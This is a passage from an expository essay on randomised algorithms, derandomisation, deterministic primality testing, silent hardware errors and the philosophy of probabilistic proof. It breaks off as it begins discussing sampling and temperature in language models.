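With a perfect checker, nobody has to trust the procedure that found the answer, which can be random, badly written or too complicated for its users to understand. The guarantee depends on the checker, which is usually much shorter and so easier to prove correct. In *Pratt's Primality Certificates*, Wimmer and Noschinski (2013) proved Pratt's system correct by showing that a number has a certificate exactly when it is prime. They used a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof, and in 2024 added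 a command for checking certificates in bulk.

The guarantee covers only what the checker tests. A checker for sorting that confirms only that each number is at least as large as the one before would accept 1, 2, 3 as the sorted form of 30, 10, 20. A full check must also confirm that the output contains the same numbers as the input, which is harder than checking their order.

Even a correct certificate can support a wrong answer if the input breaks an assumption. *Binary search* looks for a number in a sorted list by comparing it with the middle item, discarding the half that cannot contain it, and repeating. If the number is missing, the certificate is a pair of neighbouring items, one smaller and one larger than the number. On the list 9, 3, 5, 12, a search for 9 discards the first two items, then the third, and reports that 9 is absent because it would have to lie between 5 and 12. A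 checker that compares 9 with these two items will accept the certificate, although 9 is the first number on the list. The certificate proves only that the list is unsorted or does not contain 9, and checking whether the list is sorted requires reading all of it.

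## Replacing random choices with deterministic ones

Voting and checking keep an algorithm's random choices but limit the errors they can cause. *Derandomisation* removes those choices by turning a randomised algorithm into a deterministic one that solves the same problem. If this were always possible with little extra computation, no exact task would need randomness.

Most programs that make "random" choices are in one sense deterministic. They take their numbers from a *pseudorandom generator*, a deterministic procedure that turns a short starting value, the *seed*, into a long sequence that looks random. A tiny generator might multiply the last number by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after division by 16. From the seed 7 it gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15 and so on, reaching every number from 0 to 15 before it repeats. The same seed always gives the same sequence, which helps programmers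 reproduce a fault. Runs normally differ only because the program takes a new seed each time, from the clock or electrical noise.

This generator's numbers alternate between even and odd, which can make an algorithm fail. Suppose Freivalds' test for a matrix product turns each even number into 0 and each odd one into 1. With two columns and the seed 7, the test uses the list (0, 1) in every trial, so it always accepts the wrong product with rows (4, 6) and (11, 12). With real coin flips, each trial would have a one-half chance of catching that error. The proof that the test works assumes independent flips, so it covers a generator only if the test succeeds about as often with the generator's output as with real flips.

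### One string of flips for every input

In 1978 Leonard Adleman showed that a single fixed string of coin flips can replace fresh ones. Suppose a randomised algorithm answers a yes-or-no question and is right with probability at least two-thirds on every input.

1. For inputs of *n* binary digits, take the majority of 13*n* runs. By Hoeffding's bound, the chance of error on any one input falls below 2^−*n*.
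2. Write the flips for all these runs as one long string. For each input, the strings that lead to a wrong answer make up less than 2^−*n* of all strings.
3. There are 2^*n* inputs of this length. By the *union bound*, the chance that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their chances. The strings that fail on at least one input therefore make up less than 2^*n* × 2^−*n* = 1 of the total.
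4. At least one string must be left over, and it gives the right answer on every input of *n* digits. An algorithm that always uses it is deterministic and never wrong at that length.

Adleman's theorem concerned one-sided error, but the same argument covers errors in both directions.

A single string of coin flips can make the Miller–Rabin primality test correct for every odd number with 1,024 binary digits. Fewer than 2^1022 of these numbers are composite. If a random string picks the bases for 512 rounds, each composite passes with probability at most 4^−512 = 2^−1024. At most a quarter of the strings therefore let any composite of this length pass, and at least three-quarters give the right answer for every number. A good string doesn't have to be secret. Albrecht and colleagues could build composites that pass the test in libraries with predictable bases, but no composite of this length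 passes when a good string picks the bases.

The argument proves that good strings exist but doesn't identify one. The obvious way to confirm that a string is good is to try it on every number of the given length, but there are about 10^307 odd numbers with 1,024 binary digits. A string drawn at random would be good at least three times in four, but drawing it uses chance again, and nobody would know whether it was good.

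The search is feasible for small numbers. Pomerance, Selfridge and Wagstaff reported in 1980 that 3,215,031,751 is the only composite below 25 billion that passes with bases 2, 3, 5 and 7. Adding base 11 therefore makes the test correct for every number from 12 up to 25 billion. However, each input length may need its own string, and a finite program cannot store a string for every length.

### Hard problems as a source of randomness

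If a generator's seed is short enough, a deterministic program can run the algorithm once with every possible seed and return the majority answer. For an input of *n* digits, a seed of 3 log₂ *n* binary digits has only *n*³ possible values. Suppose that truly random bits give the right answer at least two-thirds of the time, and that the generator changes this share by less than a sixth. Then more than half of the seeds give the right answer, so the majority is correct. Trying every seed is fast by the standards of complexity theory, but for an input of 1,000 digits it means a billion runs.

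Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson showed in 1994 how to build such a generator from a function that is hard to compute. In a toy version, a seed of nine binary digits fills a 3 × 3 grid. The grid has twelve lines of three cells, made up of three rows, three columns and six diagonals, counting diagonals that wrap around the edges. Any two lines share at most one cell. Applying the hard function to the three digits on each line gives twelve digits from nine. Larger grids, with curves as well as straight lines, can make the output exponentially longer than the seed.

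If some fast algorithm could tell this output from real coin flips, we could use it to predict some output digit from the earlier ones at least slightly better than by guessing. Each earlier digit shares few cells with the predicted one, so if we fix the cells outside the predicted digit's line, each earlier digit depends on only a few cells and we can look it up in a small table. The predictor and the tables together would compute the hard function better than guessing, in few steps, which contradicts the assumption that the function is hard.

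Nisan and Wigderson needed a function on which every fast method does barely better than guessing. In 1997 Russell Impagliazzo and Wigderson showed that it is enough for every fast method to fail on at least one input. Part of their proof uses self-correction, which turns a method that computes a polynomial correctly on most inputs into one that is correct on all of them. So if every fast method for computing a polynomial fails on at least one input, every fast method must fail on many.

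They assume that some problem solvable in about 2^(*cn*) steps, for a constant *c*, requires circuits with at least 2^(*εn*) gates, for some *ε* above zero and every large enough *n*. *Circuits* are fixed networks of AND, OR and NOT gates, each built for inputs of one length. A natural candidate is the problem of deciding whether a program of length *n* stops within 2^*n* steps. Running the program settles the question, and a classical theorem shows that no single algorithm can do much better. The assumption is stronger than that theorem because it also rules out small circuits, which can have a different design for each input length, much like Adleman's strings.

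The conclusion is that P = BPP. *P*, the deterministic counterpart of BPP, contains the yes-or-no problems that a deterministic algorithm can solve in polynomial time. The assumption must cover circuits because the generator has to work on every input, and an algorithm with one input built in is a circuit.

### What is known about P and BPP

Clemens Lautemann found a way to restate any BPP problem without mentioning probability. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains it in *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Suppose an algorithm uses *m* coin flips and errs with probability at most 2^−*n* on inputs of length *n*. A *shift* reverses the flips at a fixed set of positions in a string of *m* flips. The correct answer is yes exactly when there are *m* shifts such that, for every string, at least one of its *m* shifted versions makes the algorithm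 answer yes.

If the correct answer is yes, a random list of shifts fails on a given string with probability at most 2^(−*nm*). There are only 2^*m* strings, so by the union bound some list fails on none of them. If the correct answer is no, each shift leads to a yes on at most a 2^−*n* fraction of the strings, so the *m* shifts together cover at most an *m* × 2^−*n* fraction. This leaves some string uncovered unless *n* is very small.

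The class *NP* contains the yes-or-no problems whose yes answers have certificates that a fast program can check. If P = NP, a fast program could determine whether some string escapes a given list of shifts, and then whether there is a list that no string escapes. P = NP would therefore imply P = BPP, so a proof that P and BPP differ would also prove that P and NP differ. Fortnow called P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026). Because it is still open, nobody has proved that any yes-or-no problem needs randomness to be solved in polynomial time.

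The corresponding question for memory was answered in October 2026, when OpenAI proved that L = RL = BPL. These classes cover problems solvable with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, which is enough for a few counters and positions. Deterministic algorithms with that little memory can therefore solve every problem that randomised ones can.

The hardness route to P = BPP depends on an assumption similar to the *exponential-time hypothesis*, which OpenAI disproved in October 2026, as Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced the hypothesis in 1999. It stated that, for some constant *c* above zero, every algorithm takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps to decide whether some choice of true and false values for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each naming three variables. The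 refutation does not disprove Impagliazzo and Wigderson's assumption, because theirs allows problems that may be much harder. It does show that years of failing to find a fast algorithm are weak evidence that none exists.

In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a different kind of lower bound, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns *algebraic circuits*. These circuits build polynomials by adding and multiplying. The *permanent* of a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*) is *ad* + *bc*, and larger matrices have longer formulas of the same type. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's lower bound on the size of circuits for the permanent grows faster than every polynomial but slower than an exponential.

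The result does not prove the assumption behind P = BPP. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones, so the bound does not carry over. The result is connected to randomness through tests on polynomials. A program can quickly test whether a complicated polynomial is zero everywhere by trying random values, as in Gat and Goldwasser's example that simplified to 2*xy*. Valentine Kabanets and Impagliazzo showed in 2004 that a more-than-polynomial bound for the permanent would give a deterministic test for algebraic formulas, but one that takes subexponential time, which can still be far longer than the random test's polynomial time.

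A special case of polynomial testing decides whether *n* men and *n* women can all pair off with willing partners. The test fills an *n* × *n* grid with a random number for each willing pair and 0 for the others. The grid's determinant is always 0 if no complete pairing exists, and very unlikely to be 0 if one does. This test has long let many processors working in parallel answer the question in time polynomial in log *n*. In June 2026 Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues posted a deterministic parallel method that also takes time polynomial in log *n*. Aaronson (2026), in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, says this resolves a problem open since the 1980s.

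### Testing for primes without chance

The deterministic primality test came before the random one. In *Riemann's Hypothesis and Tests for Primality*, Miller (1976) tried small bases in order instead of drawing them at random. The number of steps grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of digits, but Miller's proof that every composite number fails the test for some small base assumed an extended form of the Riemann hypothesis. Without that assumption, he could prove only that a test takes about *n*^(1/7) steps for a number *n*, or around 2^146 steps for a 1,024-bit number. Rabin removed the assumption in 1980 by choosing the bases at random, which introduced a small probability of error.

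The hypothesis concerns *Dirichlet L-functions*, which are infinite sums such as

1 − 1/2^*s* − 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + 1/6^*s* − 1/7^*s* − 1/8^*s* + 1/9^*s* + …

In this example the sign depends on the remainder after division by 5. Terms with remainder 1 or 4, the remainders of square numbers, have a plus sign. Terms with remainder 2 or 3 have a minus sign, and multiples of 5 are left out. The generalised Riemann hypothesis states that every nontrivial zero of such a function, extended to complex values of *s*, has real part 1/2.

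In *Miller's Primality Test*, Lenstra (1979) simplified the proof and showed that it needs only those functions of the type above in which 5 is replaced by a prime, or a product of two primes, that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. If the hypothesis holds for these functions, then for any composite number some small prime has a minus sign, and running the test with that prime as the base proves the number composite. For 221 = 13 × 17, the number that replaces 5 is 17. The prime 2 has a plus sign, since 6² = 36 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 17, but 3 has a minus sign. With base 3, the test gives the remainders 198 and 87, which prove that 221 is composite.

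Bach (1990), in *Explicit bounds for primality testing and related problems*, showed that if the extended Riemann hypothesis holds, every composite *n* has a base no larger than 2(ln *n*)² that exposes it as composite, where ln is the natural logarithm, so the test can stop there. For a number with 1,024 binary digits, this limit is about a million. By Lenstra's argument, only prime bases need to be tried, which leaves about 79,000.

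In 2002, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena introduced the *AKS test*, the first deterministic primality test to run in polynomial time without relying on any unproved assumption. It uses an old fact about expanding (*x* + 1)^*n*. If *n* is prime, it divides every coefficient except the first and last, and if *n* is composite, it fails to divide at least one of those middle coefficients. For example, the middle coefficients of (*x* + 1)^5 are 5, 10, 10 and 5, all divisible by 5, whereas those of (*x* + 1)^4 are 4, 6 and 4, and 4 does not divide 6. A large *n* gives too many coefficients to compute, so the test groups powers of *x* into a manageable number of classes and repeats the comparison for several values in place of 1. In the original version, the number of steps grew roughly as the twelfth power of the number of digits in *n*. Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance later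 reduced this to about the sixth.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions with the company's AI model Claude. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) gives a version for human readers that covers every Dirichlet L-function, including all those on Lenstra's list. Miller's test with Bach's limit is therefore correct without any assumption, and its number of steps grows more slowly than that of the AKS test.

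The random test still takes much less computation. Fifty rounds with fresh random bases bring the chance of accepting a given composite below 2^−100, whereas proving a 1,024-bit number prime by Miller's method takes about 79,000 rounds, nearly 1,600 times as many.

### Finding the cheapest network

A *minimum spanning tree* is the cheapest set of links that connects every point of a network, such as the cheapest set of cables joining a group of towns. In 1995, David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan published a randomised algorithm that always finds one, with an average running time that grows in proportion to the number of possible cables.

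1. Choose the cheapest cable from each town, since the best network always contains it. Merge the towns that these cables join, and do this once more. At most a quarter of the original number of towns remain.
2. Flip a coin for each remaining cable. Use the same algorithm to find the cheapest network made only from cables that came up heads.
3. Discard every cable that is the most expensive one in a loop it forms with that network. The best network never needs it, because the rest of the loop connects the same towns with cheaper cables.
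4. Use the same algorithm on the cables that are left.

Step 3 works however the coins fell, so the result is right on every run. The coins affect only how many cables survive. We can show that few do by flipping the coins in order of price, starting with the cheapest cable. A cable survives only if the cheaper ones that came up heads do not already connect its two ends. If a surviving cable comes up heads, it joins the network. With *t* towns the network can hold at most *t* − 1 cables, so at most *t* − 1 survivors come up heads. A fair coin takes two flips on average to produce a head, so on average there are at most 2(*t* − 1) survivors.

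If there are *m* cables and *n* towns at the start, the two smaller problems in steps 2 and 4 together have at most *m*/2 + *n*/2 cables on average. The work shrinks fast enough at each level that the total stays proportional to *m*.

The best deterministic algorithms came extremely close to linear time. Their running time had an extra factor, the inverse Ackermann function, which grows without limit but is at most 4 for any network that could physically exist. Khanna, Putterman and Song removed this factor in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (November 2026). They state that OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra generated the main ideas, which they then checked and simplified.

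Their proof first bounds the number of price comparisons. An earlier result by Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran then turns that bound into one on running time, as Zadeh (2026) explains in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*. An early explicit bound was 944 comparisons per cable. Zadeh reduced this to 5.824 and showed that for some networks every deterministic algorithm needs more than 1.641.

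Randomised algorithms still lead on related problems. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path and Minimum Cut, Almost* (Gholami and Hajiaghayi, 2026) presents an algorithm that finds the shortest routes from one town to all others in average time proportional to *m* + *n* log log log *n*, and every run that finishes is correct. The deterministic methods the paper lists for roads of arbitrary length can take longer. Its algorithm for minimum cuts is right at least two-thirds of the time, but it always returns a real cut with its true capacity, so one can repeat it and keep the smallest cut.

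### Comparing two strings

Random choices can provably reduce the number of bits two people must exchange. If Alice and Bob compare their *n*-bit strings without making random choices, they must exchange at least *n* bits for some strings.

To prove this, suppose they never exchange more than *n* − 1 bits. They can then have at most 2^(*n* − 1) different conversations. There are 2^*n* possible strings, so there must be two different strings, *x* and *y*, that lead to the same conversation when Alice and Bob both hold *x* as when they both hold *y*. If Alice holds *x* and Bob holds *y*, each message still depends only on the sender's string and the messages so far, so Alice sends what she sent when both held *x*, and Bob sends what he sent when both held *y*. The conversation is the same again, and they wrongly conclude that their strings are equal. Faster computers would not help, because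 the argument does not limit how much either of them computes.

With a random prime, the number of bits needed grows only as log *n*. For strings of a million bits, Alice can draw her prime from the first 100 million. These are all below 2^31, so the prime and her remainder together take 62 bits. The difference between two different strings of this length, read as numbers, has at most a million distinct prime factors, so the chance of a false match is at most 1% for any such pair.

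Adleman's argument also applies here. There are fewer than 2^2,000,000 pairs of different strings, and each extra random prime cuts the chance of a false match by a factor of 100, so there is a fixed list of about 301,000 primes that gives no false match for any pair. Alice and Bob could agree on this list in advance, but Alice would have to send a remainder for every prime. That takes more than nine million bits, while the string itself has only a million.

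## Whether a tiny chance of error is as good as a proof

Fifty rounds of the Miller–Rabin test with fresh random bases accept a given composite number with probability below 2^−100. Proving a large number prime takes much more work. How much certainty this adds depends partly on how reliably people or machines carry out the proof.

### Hume on fallible reasoners

Hume, in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), argues that a demonstration is only as reliable as the person who carries it out. The rules of mathematics are infallible, but people sometimes make mistakes in applying them. Hume therefore describes reason as "a kind of cause, of which truth is the natural effect", and other causes can prevent that effect. How far to trust a conclusion depends on how often the reasoner has been right before and how complicated the question is. Mathematicians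 grow more confident in a new proof each time they reread it, and more confident still when friends and then the learned world approve it. Hume concludes that their confidence was always a matter of probability.

He adds that merchants seldom trust long accounts to their clerks' skill with numbers, and rely instead on the structure of the accounts. He probably had in mind double-entry bookkeeping, which records each payment once as a debit and once as a credit, so that a slip in one column makes the totals disagree. A wrong amount copied into both columns would still go undetected.

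Hume argues that even the shortest additions are only probable. A long addition is a series of short ones, so if every short addition were certain, the total would be too. But nobody claims to be certain of the total of a very long column. The uncertainty of a short addition may still be tiny. A clerk who totals a column of 1,000 numbers correctly nine times out of ten, and is equally likely to slip at any point, gets only about one addition in 9,500 wrong.

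Hume then makes the much stronger claim that allowing for our own fallibility would leave us with no belief at all. The allowance is itself a fallible judgement, so we must lower our confidence again to correct for it, then correct that correction, and so on without end. He thinks this follows however small each reduction is, and even if each new judgement supports the one before.

But a correction can raise a probability as well as lower it. Suppose a clerk estimates from past work that a total has a 90% chance of being right, and is 80% sure that this estimate is sound. Multiplying the two gives 72%, but that would be correct only if the total were always wrong when the estimate was unsound. The chance that the total is right is really

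0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × *q*,

where *q* is the chance that the total is right if the estimate is unsound. If the clerk has been overconfident and *q* is 0.6, the result is 84%. If most of the clerk's mistakes date from the first month in the job and *q* is 0.99, the result is about 92%. Even an endless series of reductions need not reach zero. For example, 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.999 × … never falls below 0.89.

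Hume did not expect anyone to believe his conclusion. He says nature makes us judge just as it makes us breathe, and that after one or two corrections the reasoning becomes too strained to affect what we believe. He uses the argument to show that belief depends more on feeling than on thought. *Scepticism with regard to Reason* reports that the philosopher David Stove called the argument "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius", and that Hume's critic Thomas Reid agreed in the end that reason cannot defend reason. The objections to the endless series do not affect Hume's first correction, because it needs only a record of past mistakes.

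### Computers that make undetected errors

Processors also sometimes miscalculate without leaving any detectable trace. Engineers call this *silent data corruption*, and Meta (2025) says it is often due to defects in the silicon. In *Cores that don't count*, Govindaraju (2021), Peter Hochschild and other Google engineers call processor cores (the separate calculating units on a chip) "mercurial" if they develop this behaviour after passing the manufacturer's tests. Google had found a few such cores per several thousand machines, according to *Unreliability At Scale* (DSHR's Blog, 2021).

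Some of these errors were repeatable. One of Google's cores made a mistake when it encrypted data and undid the same mistake when it decrypted it, so the fault showed up only when another core tried to decrypt the data. At Facebook, a program used a power function to work out file sizes. One core always returned 0 instead of 156 for the whole-number part of 1.1^53, although it correctly returned 142 for 1.1^52, so the program treated the files as empty and did not save them.

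*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) uses systematic testing to estimate that about one in 1,000 chips in Google's data centres silently corrupts data. The rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across eleven computing platforms, and the paper treats these figures as lower bounds because its tests miss some defects. The median defective processor produced 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 51 days. Defective machine-learning chips produced wrong outputs at a similar rate during real training work.

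Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *ITHICA*, tested over 3,000 of Google's servers that were suspected or known to be defective, mainly by making programs run individual instructions twice and compare the results. Repetition on the same chip works because the defects that escape factory testing tend to cause inconsistent errors, where the same instruction with the same inputs gives different outputs depending on what else the chip has been doing. The tests exposed 100 defective servers, and the instruction checks caught 39% more of them than checks on the same programs' final outputs. The instruction checks cannot detect an error that is the same every time, like the one at Facebook.

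A deterministic program can therefore behave differently from run to run on a real chip. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective graphics processors from the clusters that ByteDance uses to train language models. When they replayed the calculation that had first raised the alarm, some chips repeated the error every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million replays. Standard tests missed over 60% of the defective chips. To find a faulty one, the engineers give two groups of processors identical data and compare the results bit by bit. This works only because they first made the training software deterministic, so any difference points to the hardware.

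### A long calculation against a short random test

If hardware can fail, a short random test may be more trustworthy than a long deterministic calculation. Multiplying Mitra and colleagues' two figures gives a chance of about one in 1.2 million that a randomly chosen chip makes a silent error in a given hour. This estimate is rough because it treats the median defective chip as typical. An hour-long calculation in which any wrong step spoils the answer would fail about that often, whereas the chance that a composite number passes fifty Miller–Rabin rounds is less than one in 10^30.

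But the random test runs on the same chips. If it takes one second, the chance of a silent error is about one in 4 billion. That is still 3,600 times safer than the hour-long calculation, but only because the test is shorter. Sixteen rounds already reduce the error from unlucky bases to one in 4 billion, and further rounds barely change the total. The 2^−100 figure applies only to a test with a faultless chip, a faultless program and truly random bases. Nobody could confirm it by experiment, because at one test per second the first failure would take about 4 × 10^22 years to appear on average.

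*What Do Mathematicians Want?* (Fallis, 2002) applies the argument to prime numbers. *Trial division* proves a number prime by checking that no whole number from 2 up to its square root divides it exactly. This can take a billion divisions for a number with 60 binary digits, whereas fifty Miller–Rabin rounds take at most about 6,000 multiplications. Fallis concludes that trial division is more likely to go wrong because it involves far more calculations.

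The number of steps matters less than he suggests. If a number is the product of two large primes, only one of the billion divisions can reveal a factor. The program wrongly reports a prime only if it skips that division or gets it wrong, so an error in any other division does no harm. The random test is better protected because at least three-quarters of the bases expose any composite. A chip would usually have to spoil many separate rounds to let one through.

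This defence does not work against a systematic fault. If a defective chip's random-number generator kept returning the same misleading base, rerunning the test on that chip would not help. Rerunning on a different machine guards against such faults, for proofs as well as random tests.

### Should mathematicians accept random tests?

For encryption, mathematicians readily use numbers that have passed a randomised primality test, but they add a number to the list of largest known primes only once someone has proved it prime. Fallis quotes David Harel's remark that very likely answers are good enough for "wealth, health, and survival" but apparently not for mathematical truth.

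Rabin's test challenges this practice because its chance of error can be smaller than the chance that a published proof contains a mistake. In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that proofs earn trust through a social process in which other mathematicians read, discuss and reuse them, much as Hume had described. Fallis retells one of their examples, in which two groups of topologists produced proofs of contradictory results. Mathematicians checked both proofs and could not find a mistake in either.

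Fallis had argued in 1997 that mathematicians have no good *epistemic* reason to reject random tests, meaning a reason to do with gaining true beliefs and avoiding false ones. His 2002 article considers several things that a proof might offer and a random test might not:

| Possible advantage of a proof | Fallis's reply |
|---|---|
| Certainty | Proofs can contain mistakes too |
| Mistakes can be found later | One published proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before anyone found the error, while anyone can rerun a random test with new bases |
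| Understanding why a result is true | Trial division gives little understanding, and mathematicians accept it |
| A safe basis for further theorems | Errors in proofs can bring down later results too |
| A guarantee, if every step is carried out correctly | This does separate proofs from random tests, but it brings no actual benefit, since people make mistakes |

Random tests can remain reliable even when a theorem depends on many of them. If a theorem relied on 1,000 numbers being prime, and each had passed a test with an error probability of 2^−100, the chance of one or more false acceptances would be at most about 2^−90.

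One objection is that trial division is an unusually slow kind of proof. Checking one of Pratt's certificates for a prime is quick, so the hardware has little time to make an error. Fallis anticipates a similar objection in discussing the newer deterministic tests. He replies that mathematicians accept trial division as a proof, so any explanation of why they reject random tests must be consistent with that. His argument therefore refutes the idea that proofs are always more reliable than random tests, but it doesn't show that the best available proof is less reliable than the random test.

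Some mathematicians, including Doron Zeilberger, want to change the practice, because some claims may have no proof short enough for anyone to produce. Fallis has some sympathy with this view, and in a 1998 mailing-list post, *more on probabilistic proofs*, was inclined to think that the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, should publish results confirmed by random tests.

### Convincing a reader who doesn't trust the author

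Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, accepts Fallis's replies for the sake of argument but identifies another difference. A proof is *transferable* if a suitable expert can become convinced just by considering its steps, without trusting the author. Rabin suggested in 2005 that random tests are "non-transferable", but did not define the word precisely.

Suppose an author reports that 221, which is 13 × 17, passed the Miller–Rabin test with bases 21, 47, 174 and 200. Readers can confirm that all four calculations are correct. Four passes with randomly drawn bases would be strong evidence that 221 is prime. But these are the only four bases from 2 to 219 with which 221 passes, and the author may have picked them for that reason. The calculations therefore convince only readers who trust that the author drew the bases at random.

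Taking the bases from a public source, such as the digits of π, doesn't fully solve the problem, because the author could choose a number to suit those bases, much as Albrecht and colleagues did with cryptographic libraries.

Easwaran thinks transferability benefits a community rather than an individual. Authors who draw their own bases have good reason to be confident in the result. But if journals accepted random tests as proofs, part of the evidence would be the author's word, and later mathematicians with stricter standards could not re-examine it. He does not claim that this benefit justifies rejecting random tests as proofs, since other sciences learn a great deal from reported experiments.

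Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replies that readers don't need the author's bases, because they can draw their own and run as many rounds as they like. Easwaran had considered this and objected that the reader would then have a different argument from the author's. Jackson answers that the same is true of ordinary proofs, which leave gaps for readers to fill. If a proof uses the fact that 3/10 is less than 4/13, one reader may check it by cross-multiplying and another by comparing decimals. Jackson treats the author's choice of bases as a historical fact, like the order in which someone proved a series of lemmas, which no reader can verify by mathematics. He also argues that a definition allowing readers only deductive reasoning would assume that deduction is superior.

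Jackson is right that readers can reach the author's level of confidence without trusting the author. Easwaran had already granted that random tests are reproducible, like experiments. The narrow difference that remains is that a proof contains all the evidence an expert needs, whereas the reader of a random test must produce new evidence, using a chip and a source of random numbers that the reader trusts. For prime numbers even this difference can disappear, because every prime has a Pratt certificate that anyone can check. The difference matters more for claims with no known short proof.

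Transferability may also be too strict a standard for proofs themselves. In *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, D'Alessandro (2023) argues that the requirement conflicts with the plausible idea that some acceptable proofs contain mistakes other experts can fix. An expert who followed such a proof step by step ought to stop at the mistake and remain unconvinced. D'Alessandro would replace transferability with a weaker requirement called corrigibility.

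### The lottery problem

In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9999% chance of losing. Yet most philosophers who study knowledge deny that a ticket holder *knows*, before the draw, that the ticket will lose. Someone who knew this would have no reason to buy the ticket or keep it. The same seems true at longer odds. Keith DeRose imagines a lottery with a million ticket holders and a winning number drawn from a range of 100 million, so that there is probably no winner. It still seems wrong for a ticket holder to say "I know I've lost".

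Hamami, in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, argues that anyone who claims to know that a number is prime from a random test must also claim this kind of knowledge:

1. Suppose Alice knows that a number *n* is prime only because it has passed many rounds of the Miller–Rabin test.
2. She also knows that no base can expose a prime as composite.
3. She can therefore deduce, and so come to know, that the next base she draws will not expose *n*.

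Drawing a base is like drawing a lottery number that wins if the base shows *n* to be composite. Before the draw, Alice's only evidence that the next base will lose is that the odds strongly favour it. Hamami concludes that if such odds cannot let a ticket holder know that a ticket will lose, they cannot give Alice knowledge either, so she knows only that *n* is very probably prime.

The main argument on the other side is that the result of a random test depends on the truth. Easwaran points out that a lottery ticket holder has the same evidence whether the ticket will win or lose. Alice's evidence is different, because a prime always passes and a composite almost always fails. Sherrilyn Roush's theory of knowledge requires beliefs to track the truth in roughly this way, and by that standard Alice knows that *n* is prime. Alexander Paseau uses the same difference to dismiss the comparison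 with lotteries.

Hamami agrees that the test tracks whether *n* is prime but denies that it tracks whether the next base will pass. If *n* were composite and Alice had been unlucky, she would still expect the next base to pass. Hamami finds it absurd that she could learn by deduction alone that she has not been unlucky, and counts this against the tracking theory. Another response is to accept that lottery ticket holders know they will lose, but Hamami has found only two epistemologists who do so, Carolyn Morillo and Baron Reed.

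Hamami also draws on Martin Smith's idea that evidence justifies a belief only if the belief's turning out false would call for an explanation. A particular ticket's winning a lottery needs no explanation, and Hamami thinks the same is true of a composite that passes the test. This is plausible for two rounds, when a composite can pass by bad luck as often as one time in 16, but much less plausible for fifty. If someone found a factor of a number that had passed fifty rounds, a faulty generator or a programming mistake would be a far more likely cause than bad luck. We would naturally look for the fault, so by Smith's standard Alice's belief may be justified.

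The argument also seems to undermine knowledge gained by ordinary calculation. Bob runs a deterministic program for an hour and claims to know its result. From this he can deduce that no chip error affected the result, although his only evidence for that may be odds of about a million to one. Hamami denies that rejecting lottery knowledge leads to general scepticism, and suggests that users of a random test are in a special position because they know beforehand that it sometimes fails. But anyone who has read Google's figures also knows beforehand that chips sometimes fail. A defender could reply that a miscalculating chip is broken, while an unlucky random test has worked as designed. That would explain why the two cases might differ even though the chip's error is far more likely, but knowledge would then depend on the kind of failure that is possible rather than its probability.

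### Confidence, knowledge and publication

Hamami's argument concerns knowledge and leaves open whether Alice may rationally accept that *n* is prime. Her confidence should depend on every way she could be wrong, including bad luck, faulty hardware and programming mistakes, and, as Rabin warned, on how rare primes are among the numbers she tests. By this standard, fifty rounds on two different machines can justify more confidence than a long new proof that few people have read. Every philosopher in the dispute can accept this.

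Whether Alice *knows* that *n* is prime depends on unsettled questions about knowledge, and running more rounds of the test does not settle them. If the possibility of bad luck rules out knowledge at an error probability of 2^−100, it also rules it out at 2^−1000. For a decision such as which prime to use in a code, her confidence is what matters, whichever account of knowledge is right.

Mathematicians can also have reasons, unrelated to either question, to insist on proofs. *Probabilistic proofs*, a post in the same mailing-list discussion, separates the issue of whether journals publish random tests from whether such tests are inferior evidence. Fallis compares the mathematicians' rule to one in medieval courts, which used circumstantial evidence to decide whom to investigate but required two eyewitnesses or a confession to convict someone of a capital crime. Random tests can similarly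 pick out likely primes for someone to prove prime later. Easwaran's point about transferability gives journals a reason to keep the rule even when an individual reader would trust the random test more. A sceptical expert can check a published proof decades later without relying on the author, and if a computer has checked the proof, the expert can rerun the check on another machine.

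## Random sampling and systematic error in language models

A language model, like a randomised algorithm, combines a fixed calculation with random choices, but nobody has proved a limit on how often its answers are wrong. It writes text in *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. To choose the next token, the program uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random using those probabilities. This draw is the only intended source of randomness. The program then adds the token to the text and repeats the process.

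*Temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours the likelier tokens. If token *i* has score *y*ᵢ, its probability at temperature *T* is

exp(*y*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*y*ⱼ/*T*).

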